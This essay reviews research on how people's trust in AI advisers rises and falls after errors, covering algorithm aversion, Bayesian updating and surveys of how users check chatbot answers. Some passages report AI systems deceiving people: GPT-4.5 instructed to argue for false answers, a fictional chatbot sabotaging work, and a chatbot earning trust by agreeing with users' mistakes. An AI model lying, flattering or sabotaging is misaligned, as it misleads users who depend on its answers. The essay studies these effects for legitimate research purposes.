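All these correlations are based on scores over many questions, and a single answer is much less informative. *Beyond accuracy* ran 12 models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several made no mistakes in the runs they completed but failed another run entirely. One bad answer may therefore be a poor predictor of even the same system's next attempt at the same task.

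### When unpredictable errors justify caution

An error on an easy question can matter a great deal without showing that the system is weak overall. Suppose half of a user's questions are easy for people and half are hard. She is choosing between two systems that are each right 90% of the time. The predictable one gets every easy question and 80% of the hard ones right, while the jagged one gets 90% of each right. If a wrong answer does 15 times as much harm as a right one does good, she should rely only on answers with at least a 94% chance (15/16) of being right. She can then use the predictable system for easy questions, but can't safely use the jagged one for either kind.

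Suppose she has one of these systems and thinks each is equally likely. She expects 95% accuracy on easy questions, which is just enough for her to rely on it. If it fails a hard question, it is more likely to be the predictable one, and her expectation for easy questions rises to 97%. If it fails an easy question, it must be the jagged one, and her expectation falls to 90%. She is then right to stop relying on it, even though the error doesn't change her estimate of its overall accuracy.

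Zhou and colleagues raise a similar concern about high-stakes uses. In their example, a user sees a model add very long numbers and therefore trusts it with sums, but it then fails at "Add 3913 and 92". Checking the answers did not solve the problem in their study, because participants often accepted wrong answers, including on easy questions. The later models also rarely declined to answer, so users had little warning when a question was beyond a model's ability.

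*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a position paper, argues that AI systems that fail unpredictably are harder to fit into a group. People who know their own weaknesses can compensate for them, and colleagues can plan around failures they understand. The paper also argues that people's intuitions about how AI performance carries over from one task to another are badly wrong. In an earlier test by Carlini, cited in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), people were only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance.

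Experience could make a jagged system safer to use by showing users where it fails. In Gans's economic model, though, users learn this slowly when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. Until they have learned enough, users with the most to lose are right to hold off using it.

Where errors do little harm, the same caution would make the user give up useful answers. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, any answer with a better than even chance of being right is worth using. The predictable and jagged systems are then equally valuable, and the user should keep using either one for all her questions, even after it fails an easy one.

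## How far one error moves trust, and how trust spreads to other tasks

Experiments have found signs that people sometimes give up on a good system after a few mistakes and sometimes keep trusting a bad one despite its mistakes. In a well-known set of studies from 2015, people abandoned a forecasting model after seeing it make errors, even though its forecasts were better than theirs. In a 2026 experiment, people who watched an AI assistant succeed and fail changed their opinion of it only about half as much as they should have.

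### Abandoning a better forecaster

In the first study in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people in a university laboratory played a business school admissions officer. They read details about real applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted each one's later success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model also predicted each applicant's success from the same details. One group saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, another saw how 15 of their own had turned out, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither.

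Every participant then made a single choice for ten more applicants, whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1. The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, and participants' own forecasts $1.38.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen the results of their own forecasts. The reported test statistics imply a gap of roughly 40 percentage points between those who had seen both sets of results and those who had not seen the model's. The gap was nearer 24 points in a later study, where the alternative was another participant's forecasts. It was about 13 to 16 points in two online studies, where people ranked US states by airline passengers and the model made about half as much error as they did. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who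 could compare the model's results with a person's had seen the model do better.

Dietvorst and colleagues named this pattern algorithm aversion. The term refers to avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative, rather than to a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that other researchers have cited the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms, although it is about the effect of seeing errors. In that paper, participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in themselves.

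These people were also reacting to more than one mistake. The model came within five percentiles only 18% of the time, so a typical participant who saw 15 of its forecasts saw about 12 that would have earned nothing. The experiment shows what people do after seeing repeated misses on a hard task, which is a different situation from seeing a chatbot get one train time wrong.

### Moving half as far as Bayes' rule

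Biswas and colleagues had 240 people do three tasks with what looked like one AI assistant: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted its answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten trials, and the order of the tasks varied. On every trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next trial right.

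The researchers judged those estimates using the beta calculation from the first section, which requires knowing how many observations a person's starting belief is worth. To find this number, they asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. Suppose someone starts at 80% and says she would move to 84% after a right answer or 64% after a wrong one. The gap is 20 points, or 1/5, so one new answer would make up a fifth of her evidence, and her starting belief is worth the other four observations.

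Bayes' rule gives the size of each step:

change in estimate = (result − current estimate) / (*n*₀ + *t*).

Here the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n*₀ is the weight of the starting belief, and *t* is the number of answers seen, including the latest. If the user who starts at 80% sees an error on the first answer, her belief should change by (0 − 0.8)/(4 + 1), a fall of 16 points to 64%. Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but on average by only 52% of the Bayesian step, which would leave her at about 72%.

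Small steps like this can add up to a large mistake. Suppose a user expects a system to be right 70% of the time, again with a belief worth four observations, and then sees it get three answers out of ten right. A full update would lower her estimate to 41%. If she updates at half speed, she ends at about 55% and still expects the system to be right more often than not, even though it is wrong most of the time.

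The figure of 0.52 has some weaknesses. It pools reactions to right and wrong answers, so a strong reaction to errors could be hidden by a very weak reaction to successes. It also relies on hypothetical questions, and if people exaggerate how much the next answer would sway them, their real reactions will look too small by comparison. Random noise in their replies also pushes the measured rate below 1, even for someone who updates perfectly. The researchers' strictest quality check kept 3,430 changes of belief out of 7,200 trials, but looser checks gave similar rates, between 0.47 and 0.49. Psychologists have found the same tendency to update too little, which they call conservatism, in experiments since the 1960s.

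### Estimates and choices

Dietvorst and colleagues' main result is about which of two forecasters people chose, while Biswas and colleagues' is about how accurate people thought one system was, so the two findings do not directly conflict. The 2015 experiment also recorded estimates of accuracy. The table gives the share of forecasts that participants in the first study expected to fall within five percentiles of the truth.

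| What participants had seen | Their estimate for the model | Their estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of results | 47% | 37% |
| Only their own results | 48% | 27% |
| Only the model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Both sets of results | 37% | 32% |
| Actual share | 18% | 14% |

These estimates show no sign of overreaction, since people who had watched the model miss most of its targets still thought it much better than it was. Their average estimate fell from 47% to 28%, which is what Bayes' rule would produce after those 15 forecasts if their starting belief carried as much weight as about nine observations. For the people who saw both sets of results, the starting belief would need to carry as much weight as about 29. In the larger of the two airline studies, the model ranked 6 of the 50 states exactly right. People who had seen none of its forecasts expected 30, and people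 who had seen ten expected 15.

People can adjust a belief too little and still change it enough to reverse a decision. Those who saw only the model's results lowered their inflated opinion of the model but kept their inflated opinion of themselves. They then rated themselves the better forecasters, so it made sense for them to bet on their own forecasts. A chatbot user is in a similar position if she checks the chatbot's answers but never checks how often she would have been right without it.

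That explanation does not work for the people who saw both sets of results. On average they still rated the model 5 points higher than themselves, yet seeing it perform had made them much less willing to bet on it. Some of this reluctance may come from how people break ties. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. In the larger airline study, Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right. Of those who had not seen its forecasts, 63% chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. This 8-point gap is closer to a real aversion because these people believed the model was better. However, participants in the first study gave their estimates after choosing and may have adjusted them to fit the choice.

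People's choices also depend on how confident they are in themselves. In one of the 2015 studies, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. Compared with participants who had stricter targets, they were more confident in their own forecasts, about as confident in the model's, and less likely to choose the model. Biswas and colleagues found that an extra 10 points of belief in the AI raised the odds of handing it a question by about 21%, while an extra 10 points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. A drop in use is therefore poor evidence of a drop in trust, since it may reflect a rise in self-confidence.

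According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, Dietvorst's later work with Soaham Bharti suggests another reason people prefer a human forecaster, which is that they will risk very bad forecasts for a better chance of excellent ones. If so, people could choose the human while correctly believing that the algorithm is more accurate on average. This may hold for other tasks, but it fits the 2015 data badly, because participants in the airline studies thought the model was also more likely to be exactly right.

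Participants in the 2015 experiment had to use all of the model's forecasts or none. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Someone who drafts a letter with a chatbot can edit the draft, so the 2015 experiment probably overstates how readily they would stop using the chatbot.

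### Recovery, and whether early errors count for more

All-or-nothing choices also prevent trust from recovering, because people who stop using a system don't see its later successes. Other experiments kept people working with a system after it failed.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid suggested a diagnosis, and the students could check it against the instrument readings before accepting it. For one group, the aid was wrong about the first fault and then right about the next 20. Another group saw 20 correct diagnoses before any error.

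An early error lowered trust sharply, and Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for it. They read this as evidence that bad experiences affect trust much more than good ones. But Bayes' rule also makes failures count for more when a system is expected to succeed. If someone expects a success rate of *m*, the number of successes needed to cancel one failure is

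*m* / (1 − *m*),

however firmly she holds the belief. That comes to 4 for a system she thinks is 80% reliable, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The students had heard that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and they had seen it make no mistakes in practice. If they expected it to be right about 95% of the time, 20 successes is almost exactly the correct number. Their ratings were on a ten-point scale of trustworthiness and cannot confirm what success rate they had in mind.

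The same formula fits the group whose first error came late. Their trust rose at first, then fell after the error to slightly below its starting level, despite 20 earlier correct diagnoses. Under the formula, a person who expected 95% accuracy should end up about where she began after 20 successes and one failure, in any order.

When a system's accuracy is constant, Bayes' rule gives the same final estimate whatever order the right and wrong answers come in. Suppose a user starts with an estimate of 80% and gives it the weight of four observations. An error on her first check lowers her estimate by 16 points, while an error after ten right answers lowers it by only 6, because she has more evidence by then. After ten right answers and one wrong one, her estimate should be 88% in either case. If the system might have changed in the meantime, for instance through an update, recent answers should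 count for more, so an early error should affect her final estimate less than a late one.

It is less clear whether people follow this. *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which a robot's unreliable behaviour damaged trust more early on than later. In its own study, 201 people used a housing website in three sessions over a week, with two searches per session. An automated adviser suggested a house that supposedly met every requirement, but in some sessions its suggestions were wrong. First impressions had a strong influence, but trust recovered, and even rose significantly, when accurate sessions followed a faulty first one. The recovery took at most four searches, far fewer than the 20 diagnoses in the spacecraft experiment. The formula predicts a difference in this direction if people expected less of a housing adviser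 than of a life-support system.

An early error can damage trust only if the user notices it. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, therefore studied the order of errors together with users' knowledge of the subject, which affects their confidence in detecting errors. A specialist may notice errors that a newcomer misses, so the same answers in the same order may affect their trust differently.

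Seeing the aid fail early had one lasting benefit in the spacecraft experiment. Students who had seen an early failure checked 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and they kept this up after their trust had recovered. When the aid gave wrong advice at the end of the session, 2 of the 44 students who had seen an early failure followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.03).

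Checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, five had opened every reading that showed the advice was wrong, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low.

### From one task to the next

Biswas and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to study carry-over, or how trust formed in one task affects expectations in another. Participants whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with belief 3.0 points higher, or 4.3 points in a simpler analysis. Two people who finish the grammar task at 40% and 70% would start the travel planning task 9 to 13 points apart.

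Part of this link could come from temperament. Some people give high ratings to everything, and in the same experiment each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting estimate about 8 points higher. The main analysis adjusts for stable differences between people, but with only two transitions per person it may not remove them all. The AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted estimates at the start of the next, though only when the researchers left participants' own beliefs out of the calculation. This is better evidence because the task order was random, so temperament can't explain it.

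The researchers call carry-over irrational because they assume that a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. But users have to guess whether the tasks are unrelated. Starting afresh is right only if success at one task doesn't help predict success at the other, and the previous section described evidence that AI models that do well at one task tend to do well at others.

How much trust should carry over from one task to another depends on how strongly abilities in the two tasks are correlated. In a standard model with bell-curve distributions, if a user thinks the two abilities vary equally from system to system and have a correlation of *r*, each point her estimate of one rises or falls should move her estimate of the other by *r* points. Participants' carry-over of 0.3 to 0.4 is therefore consistent with Bayes' rule if they believe the correlation is 0.3 to 0.4. Zhu's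 benchmark correlations averaged 0.79, so that much carry-over looks cautious for an unnamed assistant like the one in the experiment.

Carrying trust over from one task to the next still misled the participants because of how the researchers had set the AI's accuracies. People who had just seen the AI get 30% right on grammar next saw it get 60% or 90% right, while those coming from the picture questions always saw its accuracy fall. On average, each additional 10 percentage points of accuracy in one task meant 5 fewer in the next, which participants could not have known. The experiment shows that carry-over exists and roughly how large it is, but it can't show that people would be better off without it.

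In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied how closely people think an AI's abilities are connected. In January 2023, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. Two thirds of them then learned the true scores.

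People who received no feedback expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. Those who received feedback adjusted their estimates within the first four to six sets and then changed them little. After all 16 sets, their estimates were still about 0.6 questions higher for an accurate AI than for an equally accurate person.

Participants also expected the AI's scores on different topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. After the first round, people who had been paired with a less accurate AI lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where on average they had already underestimated it. They learned that it was better at some topics than others, but their estimates stayed too close to its overall average, so they underrated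 it on its best topics and overrated it on its worst.

Participants believed that a machine's abilities are more tightly linked than a person's, which Kelly and colleagues call a "general intelligence" bias. The label may be too harsh, because the AI in their study was a composite. To match the human scores, the researchers picked a language model separately for each topic and presented the results as the work of one AI, so its strengths and weaknesses resembled a person's. The participants' belief was wrong about this composite but may have been right about many real models. Their slow learning is harder to excuse, since they had seen the true scores for every topic. Today's models are far stronger than those of January 2023, and a user who meets fewer errors has less chance to learn where the model makes them.

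### From one AI system to others

Distrust can also pass from a system that failed to one that did not. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 people on failures in public services, such as errors in allocating disability or unemployment benefits. Participants learned that either an algorithm or an official had failed, then judged a different algorithm or a different official. An algorithm's failure lowered expectations of other algorithms more than a person's failure lowered expectations of other people.

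Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a habit of seeing AI systems as all alike, much as people see members of groups they don't belong to. They distinguish it from algorithm aversion, which is directed at the system that made the mistake. Outside the study, participants also could not usually have switched to a human, since citizens rarely choose who or what calculates their benefits. Citizens can decline to apply, however, and the researchers warn that a badly run system in one agency may discourage people from using services elsewhere.

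Biswas and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment in which people used the algorithms themselves. After one algorithm performed badly on a prediction task, participants were less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether moral judgements spread in the same way. Participants read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a person, that deliberately installed harmful software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the chatbot's misconduct lowered opinions of chatbot assistants in general about as much as the person's lowered opinions of human assistants. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants judged "AIs" or "humans" as a whole. This time, only the AI's misconduct lowered opinions of the whole group.

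Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. It could also be ordinary learning from unequal amounts of evidence. Most people have met thousands of others, so one more story about a dishonest colleague should barely change their view of humanity. They know few AI systems, so one bad example should change their view of AI more. The experiments also concern intent to do harm, which is only loosely related to whether a system will answer the next question correctly.

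How far distrust should spread from one system to another depends on how much the systems have in common. Longoni and colleagues doubt that government agencies' systems are much alike, because agencies build their own or buy them from different contractors. If they are right, one agency's failure should have little bearing on trust in another's system. The shared wrong answers in the medical genetics test suggest that chatbots may have more in common. A user who catches one chatbot in an error on a hard question therefore has some reason to doubt a rival's answer to the same question, but much less reason to avoid the rival for everything else.

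## Advisers that were always right or always wrong

Biswas and colleagues showed their participants the correct answer after every trial. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax law gets no such feedback unless she later finds out whether the answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this feedback matters by giving people an adviser that was right every time, half the time or never, and telling only some of them which answers were correct.

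### Four conversations and a test

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each question had two possible answers, and participants rated their confidence in their choice from 0% to 100%. The researchers picked questions that people often get wrong. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants had to decide whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). In a trial run, 90 students got 47% of the answers right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

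Each participant then discussed five of the questions with the adviser by text message, for up to five minutes per question. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a 2025 model. The researchers assigned it an answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They told most participants only that they would talk to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. They covered four questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. The adviser agreed with the participant on two of the four and disagreed on the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and Jones and colleagues counted how many people switched to its answer.

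| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Average confidence in own last answer | Switched, adviser always right before | Switched, adviser half right before | Switched, adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
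| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 95% | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 95% | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

### With and without feedback

The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the adviser's record clearly affected how many switched answers. But on the last question, which they had been very unsure about, 61% still followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

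When a question has only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can pick the other answer. A user who starts with a uniform prior and sees four wrong answers out of four should put the chance that the fifth is correct at 17%. A user who starts with a firm belief in the adviser, equivalent to 18 right answers out of 20, would still put that chance at 75% and should follow it. Few participants seem to have believed in it that firmly, since they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average. Many relied on an adviser they said they did not trust. They also could not tell whether it had made mistakes or someone had told it to mislead them, and thought the two explanations about equally likely.

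In the second experiment, 128 students went through the same procedure without feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference. The comparison with the first experiment had two weaknesses. The experiments took place at different times, and about 90% of people switched in every group, so a good record could not have raised the figure much.

The third experiment, with 420 students, dealt with both problems. The researchers decided at random who received feedback. The last question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer on that question. With feedback, 67% of people followed the adviser that had always been right, compared with 21% for the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Chance could explain this 10-point difference in favour of the always-wrong adviser.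 Its 95% range runs from about 30 points in favour of that adviser to about 10 points in favour of the always-right one, which rules out a gap close to the 46 points seen with feedback.

Everyone who switched in this experiment gave up a correct answer, so feedback protected people from the always-wrong adviser but made them more likely to accept the always-right adviser's first error. Accepting that error was still reasonable, because the adviser had been right all four times before, and feedback had shown people that two of their own four confident answers were wrong.

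Half of the students in this experiment had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint in which an "LLM Assistant" gave what it called the correct answer. Far fewer of them switched, but they too learned from the adviser's record if they got feedback, and not otherwise. Measured by the odds of switching, the record mattered about as much for hints as for conversations. People seem to have learned whether the adviser's answers were likely to be right, while its arguments separately made any answer more convincing.

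### What participants without feedback could see

These participants had very little evidence about whether their adviser was reliable. The always-right adviser agreed with their two correct answers and disagreed with their two wrong ones. The always-wrong adviser did the opposite. With either adviser, a participant who felt sure of all four answers saw two agreements and two disagreements.

The adviser's arguments gave people some clue about whether its answers were true. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, when the adviser disagreed with people during the first four questions, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. With bare hints, people accepted true answers no more often than false ones, so the conversation itself must have helped them to resist false answers.

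If participants counted the adviser as right whenever they ended up agreeing with it, the always-right adviser would have seemed right about 3.6 times out of four (2 + 2 × 0.81) and the always-wrong one about 3.0 times (2 + 2 × 0.48). Even a perfect learner starting from a uniform prior would then have expected 77% accuracy from the first and 66% from the second, and so would have trusted them almost equally. An experiment of this size could easily miss an 11-point gap.

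Jones and colleagues suggest instead that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The second experiment provides some evidence of such a gap between trust and reliance. Participants without feedback rated the always-right adviser as wrong less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 compared with 4.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally. The two explanations are compatible, because a weak suspicion may change a rating without changing a decision.

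*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* describes a more hopeful cycle, in which users trust a model, act on its answer, evaluate the outcome and adjust their trust. The cycle depends on users evaluating outcomes correctly. Each time a user takes a wrong answer for a right one, she adjusts her trust in the wrong direction.

### When people can judge an adviser without feedback

Earlier studies found that people can learn an adviser's quality without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, asked 46 people which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. Four virtual advisers, each right either 80% or 60% of the time, then gave their opinions. Participants heard each adviser 100 times. They trusted the accurate advisers more and gave their advice more weight, and feedback made no clear difference to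 either.

People can do this by noting how often an adviser agrees with them. If a user is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, then on questions with two answers

chance of agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

This is the earlier formula for apparent accuracy, with the user's chance of accepting a right answer and her chance of catching a wrong one both set equal to her own accuracy. It shows how much of the difference between a good adviser and a poor one she can see.

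| User's own accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is right 80% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time | Visible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 90% | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| 70% | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none |
| 40% | 44% | 48% | 4 points in favour of the worse adviser |

The dot-counters were right about 70% of the time, so they could see only 8 points of the 20-point difference between the advisers. A user who sees a difference this small needs more than six times as many checks to tell the advisers apart as a user who knows every answer. If people are right more often when they feel sure, giving those answers more weight can help, and Pescetelli and Yeung argue that their participants did this.

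Jones and colleagues chose the four questions that built the adviser's record so that participants had been right on exactly two of them. Participants therefore could not judge the adviser by how often it agreed with them. Their confidence would have helped little, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to the user with the tax letter. She knows her library's opening hours, so she learns a lot about the chatbot by comparing its answer with her own. If she can only guess at a point of tax law, she learns almost nothing from the comparison, however many such questions she asks. Experience therefore corrects her trust least in the subjects she knows least about, which are often the ones she needs help with.

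*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that advisers gain a reputation quickly and may lose a good one more easily than they earn it. People in that work also estimated the dates of historical events, and could learn about advisers without feedback. According to Jones and colleagues, Yaniv and Kleinberger speculated that the estimates themselves gave people clues. A user who doesn't know when the US Constitution was signed can still see that 1450 is far too early, and a close guess may help her remember. A choice between two answers is harder to judge because it gives no such clues, and a fluent explanation can make a poor answer seem plausible.

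Agreement also misleads when the user and the adviser make the same mistakes. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied the advisers' accuracy and agreement separately. Participants without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them, and accuracy made no difference to the ratings. Accuracy still had a small effect on how far they moved their answers, which suggests they had picked up more than they reported.

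Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found the same habit with software. They asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters wanted to meet again, with help from one of three models. All three models were right on 70% of the first 20 cases, but one matched the usual human prediction on 40% of those cases, another on 70%, and the third on 100%. The three models gave identical advice on the next ten cases, yet people relied most on the one that had agreed with them most, including when it was wrong. In another experiment, participants learned the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases, and their reliance depended mostly on that figure.

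The preference for agreement also affects which advisers people choose to consult. Across nine experiments with 360 people, *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) found that people without feedback could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones but leaned towards those who agreed with them. When choosing between an accurate adviser and one who tended to agree with them, people with feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while the choices of people without it varied widely. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users could therefore earn their trust by repeating their mistakes.

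### High reliance from the first question

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones. They recruited US adults online, 263 of whom took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Everyone received feedback, and the advisers had been right either always or half the time. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time.

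Those totals include questions on which the adviser confirmed what the person already thought. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, before it had a track record, 83% of people followed the AI and 50% followed the human adviser. By the last conversation, 90% followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed an AI that had been right half the time.

The researchers conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they see errors, rather than building it up from successes. In their planned test, the share of people who followed the adviser went from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, which is not a clear rise. But that test was biased against finding a rise, because the adviser argued for the true answer, which is easier to defend, in most of the first conversations and only half of the last ones. A fairer comparison, which the researchers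 added later, shows a rise from 74% to 90% that is just statistically significant (p = 0.04). A good record probably does increase trust, but there is little room for an increase when three quarters of people follow the adviser from the start.

The preference for AI may have more to do with what the advisers wrote than with what people thought of machines. About half of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to an AI, and they followed the advice about as often as those who knew it came from a person. The AI's messages were four times as long as the human advisers'. When arguing for a true answer, human advisers said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. The human advisers were also ordinary participants, who often had to defend an answer they had not chosen. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would follow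 a chatbot over a human expert, such as an accountant.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, also found that people relied heavily on AI advice. Across three experiments, they gave 1,372 people puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, along with a chatbot they could consult. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time, Shaw told PsyPost (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). Because these people chose to ask for help, they may have been more willing to accept it than those who did not open the chat.

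### How far the results apply

Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, so people may have followed the advice because nothing was at stake. Shaw and Nave's third experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because faulty advice still made people less accurate when they were paid for each correct answer and given feedback.

The choice of questions matters more. Jones and colleagues picked questions that mislead intuition, which left people with almost no knowledge they could use to judge the adviser. The results without feedback are therefore close to the worst case. A nurse who asks a chatbot about nursing would probably do better, though they found that people who called themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

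Those results also come only from psychology students at one US university, whose average age was about 21. The older adults in the fourth experiment all received feedback, so nobody knows whether they would have followed an always-wrong adviser as readily without it.

Ordinary chatbots are rarely wrong every time, and their developers do not normally instruct them to defend false answers. Their errors could be easier to spot, because a model without that instruction might express doubt, or harder, because it might argue more convincingly for a mistake it had not been told to make. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned the false answer it was supposed to defend, including in more than half of the sourdough conversations where it had to argue for day 5.

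Five short conversations in one sitting are also very different from months of use. More conversations alone would not help a user who can only guess whether the answers are right, but over time she may find out whether some of them were. This feedback is often late and hard to interpret, since a tax office may reject a well-argued letter or accept a poor one. It also builds up slowly. If she reliably learns the truth about one answer in ten, she will need 1,000 answers to get 100 checks. If all 100 checked answers were correct and were a fair sample of the rest, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3%.

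## How the public checks AI answers, and how many people stop checking

Chatbot users seldom learn which answers were wrong unless they check for themselves. Researchers can rarely watch them check, so most evidence on how often people do it comes from what they report in surveys.

### What people say they do

In May 2025, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults and asked them to say in their own words whether they checked generative AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never.

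The 75% covers different habits. It includes the 13% who said they always check, but also 28% who simply said yes, which could mean they check every answer or one in fifty. Only 25% mentioned comparing results with another source, such as a website or a human expert. Others may have done this without mentioning it, but by checking, some people meant reading the text for grammar and tone, which would not catch a wrong date.

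People can also spot-check an answer by comparing it with what they already know, without calling it checking. One respondent said they might not double-check an answer on a familiar subject because they trusted themselves to know whether it was accurate.

Many respondents relied on a web search, which may be a less independent check than it seems. Kelley and colleagues cite a finding that most US adults have seen AI summaries in their search results. So some people who look up a chatbot's answer are comparing it with another AI system's answer, and both may contain the same mistake.

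In the same month, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI system at least monthly (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). They asked how often people took each of seven steps to verify an answer, such as searching online, reviewing the chatbot's sources or talking to a friend. They found that 947 people verified answers some of the time, 39 never did and 14 always did.

In the same survey, 81% of people said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, and 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy. That confidence looks too high, because in a related experiment people rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones (3.6 and 3.8 on a five-point scale). Some of the 19% who reported no false answers had probably received one without noticing.

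*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed German-speaking adults in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used AI, 38% said they always verify its answers, 51% said they verify selectively, and 11% said they never do. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, so the participants may be more careful than the general public.

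### How people start and stop checking

Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they had learned to check AI answers after seeing mistakes. One always checked because they had "personally seen it make mistakes before". Another checked everything because of "so many mistakes in very simple prompts".

Others, by contrast, had come to check less. One wrote, "At first I would check the results of AI", and explained that long use had made them more trusting. Another hardly ever checked because the answers were usually accurate. Some seem never to have checked at all, giving reasons such as laziness, a belief that the AI draws on the whole internet, or the feeling that checking defeats the purpose of a quick tool.

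Kelley and colleagues did not count how many people followed each path. The 24% who rarely or never check include people who never started, so the share who stopped checking is unknown. Most people who described errors mentioned several, so their accounts do not show that a single mistake is enough to create a lasting habit.

Both paths could result from the same sensible rule. Suppose an undetected error is 20 times as bad for a user as having to check an answer. Checking the next answer is then worthwhile as long as she thinks the chance of an error is above 5%. If she starts from a uniform prior and catches every error, her estimate falls below 5% after 19 correct answers in a row, and she stops. If one of her checks finds an error, she needs 39 checks in total before she can stop, and if two do, she needs 59, so someone who keeps finding errors may never stop.

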